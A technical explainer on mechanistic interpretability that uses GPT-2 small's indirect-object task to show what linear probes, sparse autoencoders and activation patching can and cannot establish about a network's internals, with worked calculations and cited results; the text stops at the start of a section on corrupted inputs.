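# What Probing, Patching and Circuit Analysis Can Show About a Neural Network

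## What a claim about a network's internals can say

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its output. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the parameters, often many millions of numbers. Nobody writes down the steps they carry out, so researchers try to work them out by studying the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. It also describes work in the opposite direction, which starts from a human concept and looks for parts of the network that correspond to it.

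Most of the evidence comes from a few kinds of methods. Probing trains a small model to predict some property from the numbers inside the network. Patching and related methods replace or remove some of those numbers and record the change in output. Circuit analysis looks for a small set of connected parts that produces a given behaviour. Researchers often describe the results with the same everyday verbs, saying that a part "represents" a name or "does" the copying, but these claims differ greatly in strength. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) judged that about half of the published claims they examined could be read as stronger than the evidence allows. They want researchers to state the exact quantity each claim concerns, the interventions behind it and the rival explanations that remain.

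### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

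Between input and output the network works with vectors, lists of numbers of a fixed length. It first converts each token, together with its position, into a vector. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

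$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention layer has added its part. Applied layer after layer, the rule makes the final stream a plain sum of the initial vector and everything that later layers added. Much of interpretability rests on this, because a sum allows a researcher to ask what a single term contributes. The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, through which the size of one term does affect the weight of the others.

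Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key determines how much weight that key's position receives, and the weights add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the value vectors, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

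A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in between are the layer's neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits.

An activation is any number or vector that the network computes internally on a given input. A component is a named part whose output a researcher can replace, such as a head, an MLP layer or a neuron. A property of the text may correspond to a direction or to a subspace of several dimensions, rather than to a component. A direction is a line in the space of activation vectors that mixes many neurons.

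### The running example

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it handles a task they call indirect object identification. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, and every name is a single token.

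Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total, so the difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A difference of 0 means the names are equally likely, and a difference of 3 means "Mary" is about 20 times as likely as "John". The measure doesn't include the logits of any other tokens, so a network could score well on it and still give its highest probability to "the".

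Many tests also need a matched input that gives no support for the original's right answer. Wang and colleagues keep the template but use three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical, but no name occurs twice, so neither Anna nor Tom is the single correct answer. The network's run on the original sentence is called the clean run, and its run on the altered one is called the corrupted run.

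### Five claims of rising strength

About this one behaviour a researcher might assert any of the following.

1. The activations at the last token contain the information which of the two people occurs twice.
2. Changing the output of a particular attention head changes the logit difference.
3. The network needs this head in order to prefer "Mary"; or, differently, this head is enough to produce the preference.
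4. These heads, with these connections between them, together carry the behaviour.
5. The network runs this algorithm: find the names, remove the one that occurs twice, output the one that remains.

The claim that information is present means that some probe from a stated family can predict the property from the activations. In the example, the probe would predict whether the repeated name was the first or second of the pair. The claim is false if no probe in the family beats chance on sentences it was not trained on. A failed search with linear probes therefore refutes only the claim about linear probes. A successful probe does not show whether later layers use the information.

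To state the claim about change exactly, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat the network as a causal graph. Each component is a mediator, a node that lies between input and output. Its indirect effect is

$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)),$$

where *x* is the input, *m* the output measure, *z* the component, $z_1$ the value that the component takes by itself and $z_2$ the value that the researcher puts in its place. The symbol *do* marks a value set from outside. The claim is false if this effect is zero for the inputs and replacement values that the claim names. It needs both qualifications, since a head may matter on one template and not on another, or respond to one replacement value and not to another.

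Presence and effect are independent. Information can be present in the activations without the network using it. A head might also output nearly the same vector on every sentence, so that a probe couldn't recover names from it, yet removing the head could still ruin the answer because later layers depend on that constant. The claims are listed by how much they assert about the mechanism, but each claim doesn't necessarily imply the one before it.

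Mueller and colleagues take a two-part test for causal dependence from the philosopher David Lewis. The effect must occur if the cause does, which corresponds to "enough", and must not occur if the cause does not, which corresponds to "needed". Part of a network can meet one condition without meeting the other. Wang and colleagues give a toy case in which two identical, separate circuits feed their results into an OR operation. Either circuit is enough for the behaviour, so neither is needed. If the operation is AND instead, both circuits are needed and neither is enough on its own.

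The claim that the head is necessary is false if the network still prefers "Mary" after researchers ablate the head, that is, replace its activations with uninformative values. The claim that the head is sufficient is false if copying its clean output into the corrupted run does not restore the preference for "Mary". Both results depend on what the rest of the network is doing. In the copying test, the other components still process the corrupted input. Copying the head's output can restore the preference while those components are working, but may have no effect once researchers ablate them.

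The fourth claim is about a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that someone holds responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues propose one with 26 attention heads. A proposed circuit may include parts that contribute nothing. It may also omit necessary parts, in which case the behaviour disappears when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. An omission is less obvious in the OR case, where one of the two circuits reproduces the behaviour perfectly in isolation, but an account that names only this circuit leaves out half of what the network uses.

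A claim about an algorithm is more specific still, because it assigns a meaning to the activations that pass between the network's parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) divide such a claim into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", a mapping from activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. They call a mapping consistent if running a step in the network and then translating the resulting activation gives the same value as translating the starting activation and then running the step in the algorithm.

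Suppose the mapping places the variable "repeated name" in the output of certain heads. While the network runs on the Mary-and-John sentence, a researcher can replace that output with its value from a sentence where Mary occurs twice. With this change, the algorithm returns "John". If the network still ranks "Mary" above "John", the claim is false as stated, though the error may be in the location rather than the algorithm.

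### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence from one level does not in general answer a question from a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the scheme to interpretability. For the running example the questions might read:

- Association: across many such sentences, does a large activation in this head go together with a large logit difference?
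- Intervention: if a researcher sets the head's output to its value in the corrupted run, how much does the average logit difference change?
- Counterfactual: on this sentence, where the network preferred "Mary", would it have preferred "John" had the head's output been different?

Observation is enough to answer the first question, and a probe supplies this kind of evidence. Observation alone cannot answer the second, because an earlier layer may feed both the head and the answer, making them vary together even if the head has no influence on the answer. Patching answers the second question directly. The third is harder to answer because it concerns one particular run that has already happened and requires deciding what stays fixed while the head changes.

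Joshi and colleagues class patching as interventional evidence and necessity as a counterfactual claim. In their view, a counterfactual claim needs a structural model, which specifies how the variables determine one another and which outside factors stay the same. This requirement is fairly easy to meet when the claim is about a component's effect on the logits. A transformer's input fully determines its logits, so a second run on the same sentence, with only the head's output replaced, gives the logits that the network would have computed. The requirement is harder to meet when the claim is about something other than a component. For example, many different changes to the activations could count as removing the information that John occurs twice, and the result may depend on which of them a researcher makes.

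The problem is also serious for the words a model prints. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) points out that two causal models can agree on the results of every intervention and still disagree on counterfactuals. Suppose "Mary" has probability 0.9 normally and 0.5 after an intervention, "John" is the only alternative, and the sampler draws a random number *u* uniformly between 0 and 1. One sampler prints "Mary" whenever *u* is below the current probability. A second follows the same rule when that probability is at least 0.8, but otherwise prints "Mary" whenever *u* is above one minus the probability. Both print "Mary" at the correct rate with and without the intervention, but if *u* is 0.3, the intervention changes the second sampler's word to "John" and leaves the first's as "Mary".

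Suppose a run printed "Mary", so *u* was below 0.9, and we rerun the altered network with the same *u*. Under the first sampler, the altered network prints "Mary" if *u* is below 0.5, which has a chance of 5 in 9. Under the second, it prints "Mary" if *u* is between 0.5 and 0.9, which has a chance of 4 in 9. No number of fresh samples can distinguish the two samplers. Ravfogel and colleagues deal with this by specifying a sampler that adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and prints the token with the highest total. A counterfactual then means a rerun with the same noise. They defend this choice by its simplicity and by precedent in research on decision-making, not by evidence that rules out the alternatives.

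### What the evidence can fix

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to measure. An example is "the average change in logit difference, over sentences from the 15 templates, when the head's output is replaced with its value from the matched sentence with three unrelated names". "The importance of this head" is too vague to be an estimand. Changing the templates, the replacement value or the output measure changes the estimand, so two competent studies of the same head can report different numbers and both be correct. The estimator is the procedure that approximates the estimand from a finite sample.

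A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence fixes it, in the sense that every explanation compatible with the evidence gives it the same value. Explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart form an equivalence class. Wang and colleagues describe their task in two ways that make a convenient case:

- Rule A: output the name that is not the subject of the last clause.
- Rule B: remove every name that occurs twice, and output the name that remains.

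Both rules give the same answer on every sentence from the templates, so they belong to one equivalence class. We can identify the network's rate of correct answers from those sentences, but no number of them will show which rule it follows, if either. A different kind of text can help, such as "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was in a hurry. John gave a drink to". Rule A still gives "Mary", while Rule B removes both names and has nothing left to output.

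The same difficulty arises inside the network. In statistics, a model's parameters are identifiable if data determine them uniquely, and Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations. They count two explanations as incompatible if both cover the same behaviour at the same level of simplification but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. For example, exclusive-or is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One can compute it as "A or B, and not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same output for all four possible inputs, so a researcher could tell them apart only by finding and changing the intermediate values.

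Evidence can therefore fall short of a claim in two ways, which call for different remedies. A probing result cannot prove that the network uses the repeated name, because it comes from too low a level; that claim needs an intervention. A patching result may come from the right level and still not prove that someone has found *the* circuit, since showing that one set of parts works does not show that no other would. Further interventions of the same kind may not rule out the other possible circuits. Joshi and colleagues compare this to telling apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Repeatedly looking at them and weighing them will not distinguish them, but a magnet will.

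## Reading information from activations: probes and learned features

Observation is the easiest of the three kinds of evidence to collect, and researchers mostly collect it with probes. According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to test whether activations contained information about parts of speech, sentence length and similar properties. More recently, researchers have also used sparse autoencoders, which learn patterns in activations without researchers specifying the patterns in advance.

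### Building a linear probe

In the running example, the property might be whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening pair. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" gets the label 1, because the second name is repeated. The same sentence with "John and Mary" as the opening pair gets the label 0. A researcher runs GPT-2 small on a few thousand such sentences without changing its parameters and saves one vector per sentence, such as the 768 numbers of the residual stream at the last token after layer 8.

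The simplest probe is a logistic regression on these saved vectors. It has one weight for each of the 768 numbers, plus a constant:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the saved vector, *w* the weights and *b* the constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The vector *w* defines a direction in activation space, and the probe's output depends only on how far *h* lies along it. For properties with more than two values, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses softmax(*Ah* + *b*), where the matrix *A* has one row per label.

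The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences held out from training. With balanced labels, guessing gives 50%. Some papers instead report the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

A good score supports the claim that this class of probe can decode the property from this layer, on inputs drawn in this way. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe that predicts whether a chatbot will refuse a request. They accept the conclusion "Refusal is decodable from this layer", but not that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there.

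### Decodable does not mean used

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this gap by training networks on a task for which a certain property was useless. The task was to determine whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The networks were small sentence encoders of a type older than the transformer.

Ravichander and colleagues trained one group of networks only on pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, which make up 69,652 of the 392,702 pairs in the full training set. Since tense never varies in these pairs, it can't help a network choose an answer. They trained the other group on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then froze all the networks and trained probes to predict the tense of new sentences. The probes were nonlinear, with a hidden layer of 200 units. No word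 that reveals a sentence's tense appeared in both the probe's training data and its test data, so a probe could not succeed by memorising such words.

The probe scored almost the same on both groups. For one type of encoder, it predicted tense with 82.79% accuracy from the networks trained only on the past tense and 82.93% from the ordinary ones, compared with 50% for guessing. When the experiment fixed the number of the subject (singular or plural) instead, the figures were 78.81% and 79.53%. A probe's score is therefore very weak evidence about whether a network's task requires the property.

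Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When the networks started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.40% for ordinary training data. But even then the two groups hardly differed, at 63.07% for past tense only and 63.75% for ordinary pairs.

The automatic procedure that selected past-tense pairs for this experiment agreed with an established set of tense labels only 89.37% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got in. A second experiment avoids this problem by using artificial strings of letters. The network's task is to determine whether two strings start with the same letter, *a* or *b*. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* at a random later position in a random half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but probes still detected it well above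 chance. Networks with fewer units solved the task just as well, but probes found the *c* in them less often. This may mean that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

A successful probe may also have found something that is only correlated with the property. Ravichander and colleagues doubt that probing alone can identify that correlate. Testing whether the network uses the decoded information requires an intervention, such as removing that information and checking whether the output changes.

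### How much of the score belongs to the probe

The probe is also a trained model, and a powerful one may learn much of the task itself. For example, a probe trained to predict each word's part of speech could identify the word from its activation and output the tag that word usually had in training. Its accuracy would be high even if the network had computed nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang measure this ability with a control task. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keep it the same wherever the word occurs, so "run" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence. The tags follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

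They ran the comparison on ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent layers, using about 40,000 training sentences and 45 tags. They also trained probes on a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. For this they used a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
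|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, much narrower | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical dependence | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependence | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The wide hidden layer adds 0.1 points on real part-of-speech tags and 21.6 points on random ones, so nearly all its extra power goes into memorising. The reason for its 3.3-point gain on the second task's real labels is less clear. Hewitt and Liang think a bilinear probe may miss some information about sentence structure. But the hidden-layer probe learns random labels even better than real ones, so its gain could also come from memorising.

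Selectivity can change how we compare layers. A linear probe tags parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage comes from word identity, which is easier to read from that layer, rather than from a better representation of grammar.

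This also exposes a problem with the measure, because a control task is supposed to measure the probe alone, but memorising a word's tag requires recognising the word from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that uses a prompt to the language model instead of a separate classifier. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This low selectivity made it look like the least trustworthy probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that random labels do not guarantee that the activations contain nothing relevant to the control task.

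Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that a particular result is wrong.

### Counting the effort

Accuracy also doesn't measure the probe size or amount of training data needed to achieve it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for this by measuring how much the activations help to compress the labels.

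Suppose Alice has both the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability *p* to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is about 0.15 bits when *p* is 0.9 and one bit when it is 0.5. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message also needs enough bits for him to reconstruct it.

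One way to do this is to let them train it together. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any probe. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They train again on everything sent so far, and continue with blocks that roughly double in size until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

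where *K* is the number of possible labels, $t_i$ the number of labels sent by the end of block *i*, *S* the number of blocks, and $p_{\theta_i}$ the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. The *x* are activations and the *y* labels. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, the probe learns it from few examples and the later blocks are cheap. Voita and Titov also use a second method, which puts an explicit price on the probe's weights. The two methods gave similar results.

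They repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison on ELMo with a larger probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Code length ranked the real tags as better represented, since they took 173 kilobits to encode and the random tags took 302. One layer up, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random tags 515.

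Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on the lowest layer, and accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of them, while code length never did. Changing only the random seed also changed the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two upper layers. But all ten probes were of the same general type, with one or two hidden layers, so the results do not show that code length would be as stable across very different kinds of probe.

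### The case for the strongest probe

The opposite view is that a probe cannot be too powerful. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that if we want to know how much information activations contain, we should measure exactly that. The standard quantity is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation *R* reduces uncertainty about the property *T*:

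$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the activation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe *q* gives an upper limit on it, $H_q(T \mid R)$, which is the average number of bits per label that the probe's predictions leave unexplained. Every probe therefore underestimates the information, and the best probe underestimates it least, so on this view deliberately choosing a weak probe only makes the estimate worse.

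Pimentel and colleagues also question why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising many words. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their nonlinear probe often mistook "Systems" in a company name for a plural, and suspected that it was combining cues that the network might keep separate. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the nonlinear probe was more accurate overall, so a simpler probe would mislead us more often.

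They tested their approach on the multilingual version of BERT, a transformer from Google. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits, and their best probe on BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23. But a probe on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, reduced it to 0.39, so context contributed only 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages they tested. In theory, BERT's activations should never do worse, because they almost certainly determine which word the network is reading. BERT did worse in some languages because the probes were imperfect and trained on limited data.

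Pimentel and colleagues conclude from this argument that if no two sentences produce the same activations, a perfect probe could recover everything a sentence contains from its activations, because the activations determine the sentence. In the running example, a perfect probe could read the repeated name from the last token simply because the name is repeated in the text. We would learn about the sentence, but not about how GPT-2 small processes it.

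So the dispute is about two different quantities, the total information and how easy it is to extract. A strong probe is right for estimating the total, but for a network's activations the total is often known in advance. Researchers usually want to know whether the information is in a convenient form. Pimentel and colleagues agree that this matters and call for a proper definition of ease of extraction, but they do not attempt one. Code length is one candidate for such a definition.

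Using only linear probes is a cruder way to define ease of extraction, but a transformer's structure partly justifies it. Attention heads and MLP layers both start by rescaling the residual stream and multiplying it by a matrix. If a linear probe can extract a property, the next layer could also extract it in a single step, though it may not use it.

### When the inputs change

A probe's held-out accuracy applies only to inputs like those in its training set. This is a serious limit for probes meant to detect false statements or deceptive answers, because people will use them on inputs that differ from the training examples.

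A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose a network records in one direction whether a statement is true, and in a second, perpendicular direction whether it contains the word "not". Apart from a little noise, the activation is

$$h = t\,u + n\,v,$$

where *u* and *v* are the two directions, each of length one. The number *t* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *n* is +1 for statements without "not" and −1 for statements with it. Now suppose that, by an oversight, every true statement in the training data is without "not" and every false one contains it. Then *t* and *n* are always equal, and a probe can read either direction, or any mixture of the two, with the same success. The usual penalty on large weights makes it use both equally.

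The held-out test does not reveal the problem, because its statements have the same flaw and the probe gets nearly all of them right. On a new set that contains all four combinations equally often, the probe still gets the familiar half right. On the other half, the two directions cancel out and its answers depend on noise, so total accuracy is about 75%. If the network records "not" twice as strongly as it records truth, the probe follows the word "not" whenever the two disagree, and accuracy on the new set falls to 50%.

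*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this kind of problem underspecification, meaning that many predictive models fit the data equally well and the data do not show which of them will predict well on other data. It recommends narrowing the range of models, for instance by limiting their capacity. Limiting capacity helps prevent memorising, but it would not have helped here, because the probe was already linear and the penalty on its weights led it to the mixture. Training statements that separate truth from the word "not" would have solved the problem.

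Researchers can also test for a specific confounding factor they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict whether patching in an internal state from the model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might predict success from position alone. To test this, the paper trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The shuffling preserves the relationship between position and success but removes any other relationship between the states and the labels.

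The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. Position alone therefore does not explain their success. The test does not rule out uncontrolled confounding factors or show how well the probes would do on other tasks.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only properties for which someone has prepared labels. Researchers can look for other properties by examining single neurons, but Sharkey and colleagues note that one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate these kinds of input. They learn a large set of directions, called features, and can rebuild any activation from a few of them.

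In its standard form, a sparse autoencoder turns an activation *x* into a longer vector *f* and then tries to recover *x* from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{e}\,x + b_{e}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{d}\,f + b_{d}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *f* measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. The columns have a fixed length of one. Training minimises

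$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

over a large number of activations. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a charge for every active feature, and a larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer of them. Some newer versions drop the charge and simply limit how many features may be active at once.

A sparse autoencoder's training objective does not include the network's output or human concepts, so Joshi and colleagues class sparse autoencoders with probes, as evidence of association. In their account, a trained autoencoder gives a sparse description of the activations it was trained on, but does not show that this description is unique or that the network computes with these features. Researchers do build circuits from sparse features, but claims about those circuits need to be tested with separate interventions.

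### What a feature's label shows

Features come without names, so researchers usually collect passages of text on which a feature is strongly active and have a language model write a short description of what the passages have in common. To test the description, a language model given only the description and new passages predicts where the feature will be active. The score measures how well these predictions match the feature's actual activity.

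A high score shows that the description separates text that activates the feature from text that does not. How much this means depends on the comparison text. Suppose a feature is active only on names that occur for the second time, but its description is just "names". The test uses 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that do not, five of which contain a name. Predictions based on the description are correct for all 50 active passages and 45 of the others, for a score of 95%. If all 50 comparison passages had contained a name that occurs once, the score would have been 50%. The difference between "names" and "names that occur for the second time" would be crucial to the analysis of GPT-2 small's name task.

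The label also describes only what turns the feature on, not how the feature affects later layers. Joshi and colleagues point out that the score does not confirm any causal role. They add that automatic labels can score well even on random structure, so comparison with untrained networks is important.

### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

Researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder may learn. If sparse autoencoders recovered the network's own basic units, a larger one should find the same features as a smaller one, and perhaps some others. Leask and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and inserting features from a larger one into a smaller one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) reports that about a third of the larger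 autoencoder's features were absent from the smaller one. Leask and colleagues also found that the larger autoencoder's features could be broken down into combinations of the smaller one's features.

The missing third is not very surprising by itself, since the smaller autoencoder may have lacked space. The second result is more damaging because it suggests that a large autoencoder's features are not basic units.

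The training objective helps explain why. Suppose two perpendicular features are often active together, each with strength 1. Representing them separately incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them can represent both with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. An autoencoder with features to spare can therefore lower its total penalty by adding this combined feature, even if the network's computation treats the two as separate. A smaller autoencoder may have no feature to spare for it.

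Lin and Liu go further, arguing that if there is no one correct set of features, the decomposition is arbitrary up to rotation and attributing behaviour to individual features is unjustified. That is too strong, because rotating the directions changes the sparsity penalty, so the training objective favours some sets of directions over others. But the evidence shows that the favoured set depends on the dictionary size the researcher picked, which is reason enough not to call a feature *the* unit for a concept.

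Joshi and colleagues describe a way to get a firmer result by changing the training data. Their method, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, except for their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it can't separate them. As in the example of truth and "not", the remedy is data in which one concept changes without the other.

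### Probes built from sparse features

Researchers can also train a probe on the feature activities *f* instead of the original activation *x*. This cannot add any information, because the autoencoder computes *f* from *x* alone. But the information could be easier to use in this form, so that the probe needs fewer examples or relies on fewer accidental patterns. Researchers can test this by comparing the probe with an ordinary one trained on the same activations.

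*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study of such probes by Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that sparse autoencoders often fail to generalise. One possible reason, suggested by the earlier example, is that even if an autoencoder had separate features for truth and for "not", training a probe on the flawed dataset would not favour the right one.

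## Replacing activations: what patching a component shows

Researchers test whether a network uses the information a probe finds by changing an activation and measuring the effect on the output. The most common method is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another.

### Patching one head

In the running example, we can make a corrupted sentence by changing only the final name, so that it ends "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". Both sentences have the same number of tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

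Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the network:

1. Run it on the clean sentence and save the output of every component of interest.
2. Run it on the corrupted sentence and record the logits.
3. Run it on the corrupted sentence again, but replace the output of one attention head with its saved clean output. All later layers then compute as usual from the altered residual stream.

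The researcher reads the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", in each run. Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The normalised recovery is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 0.75.$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a recovery of 1 means it restored the full clean difference. The value can also be greater than 1, or negative if the head's clean output favours the wrong name. Researchers usually repeat the third run for each of the 144 heads and average over many pairs of sentences. The recoveries of different heads need not add up to 1, because the effect of one head can depend on what the others are doing.

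A recovery of 0.75 means that putting this head's clean output into the corrupted run moves the logit difference three quarters of the way back to its clean value. It does not show that the head computed the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the saved output comes from a run in which every earlier layer also had clean input. A head that only passes on a finished result can therefore score as high as the heads that computed it. In the extreme case, patching the whole residual stream at the last token after the last layer always gives a recovery of exactly 1, because the logits depend on nothing else.

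Path patching, a variant in which the change reaches only one chosen later component, can help separate these roles. Researchers can also replace a single direction within the head's output to narrow down which part of the output matters.

### Restoring a part and corrupting it

Researchers call the procedure above denoising, because it puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. Noising does the reverse, putting a corrupted activation into a clean run. Denoising tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give opposite results, as a numerical version of the earlier example of parts joined by OR or AND shows.

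Suppose two heads, A and B, each send a signal on the clean sentence and none on the corrupted one. In one network, the logit difference is 3 if at least one head sends its signal, and −1 otherwise. In another, it is 3 only if both heads do, and −1 otherwise. The table shows the results of patching A alone, which are the same as those of patching B alone.

| Connection | Denoising: restore A in the corrupted run | Noising: corrupt A in the clean run |
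|---|---|---|
| A OR B | Only A sends a signal; difference 3, full recovery | Only B sends a signal; difference 3, no loss |
| A AND B | Only A sends a signal; difference −1, no recovery | Only B sends a signal; difference −1, total loss |

Using only noising would lead someone to dismiss both heads in the OR network, although together they produce the whole behaviour, and using only denoising would do the same for both heads in the AND network, although the network needs each of them.

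In the AND case, A carries half of what the network needs, but restoring it alone leaves the output unchanged. So the case also shows that a null result doesn't mean a component lacks relevant information. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, gives the common but mistaken explanation that the information was "encoded elsewhere".

AND connections are probably common, because later components often combine the results of earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda give the invented example of a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted input consists of random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and the initial vectors of both words are all necessary. Denoising picks out only the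 neuron. Restoring its output is enough because that output already reflects both words, whereas restoring the head alone leaves the neuron without "Peace" at its own position. Successful denoising therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, through which all the relevant information passes, rather than the whole circuit.

Even both tests together can miss a component. For example, a network might produce a behaviour when heads A and B both work, or when heads D and E both work. Restoring A in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted, and corrupting A in the clean run has no effect because D and E still work. A scores zero in both tests even though it is part of one of the pairs. To detect its role, a researcher would have to patch several heads at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of heads patched. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs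 of heads and 487,344 groups of three.

### What the corrupted input changes

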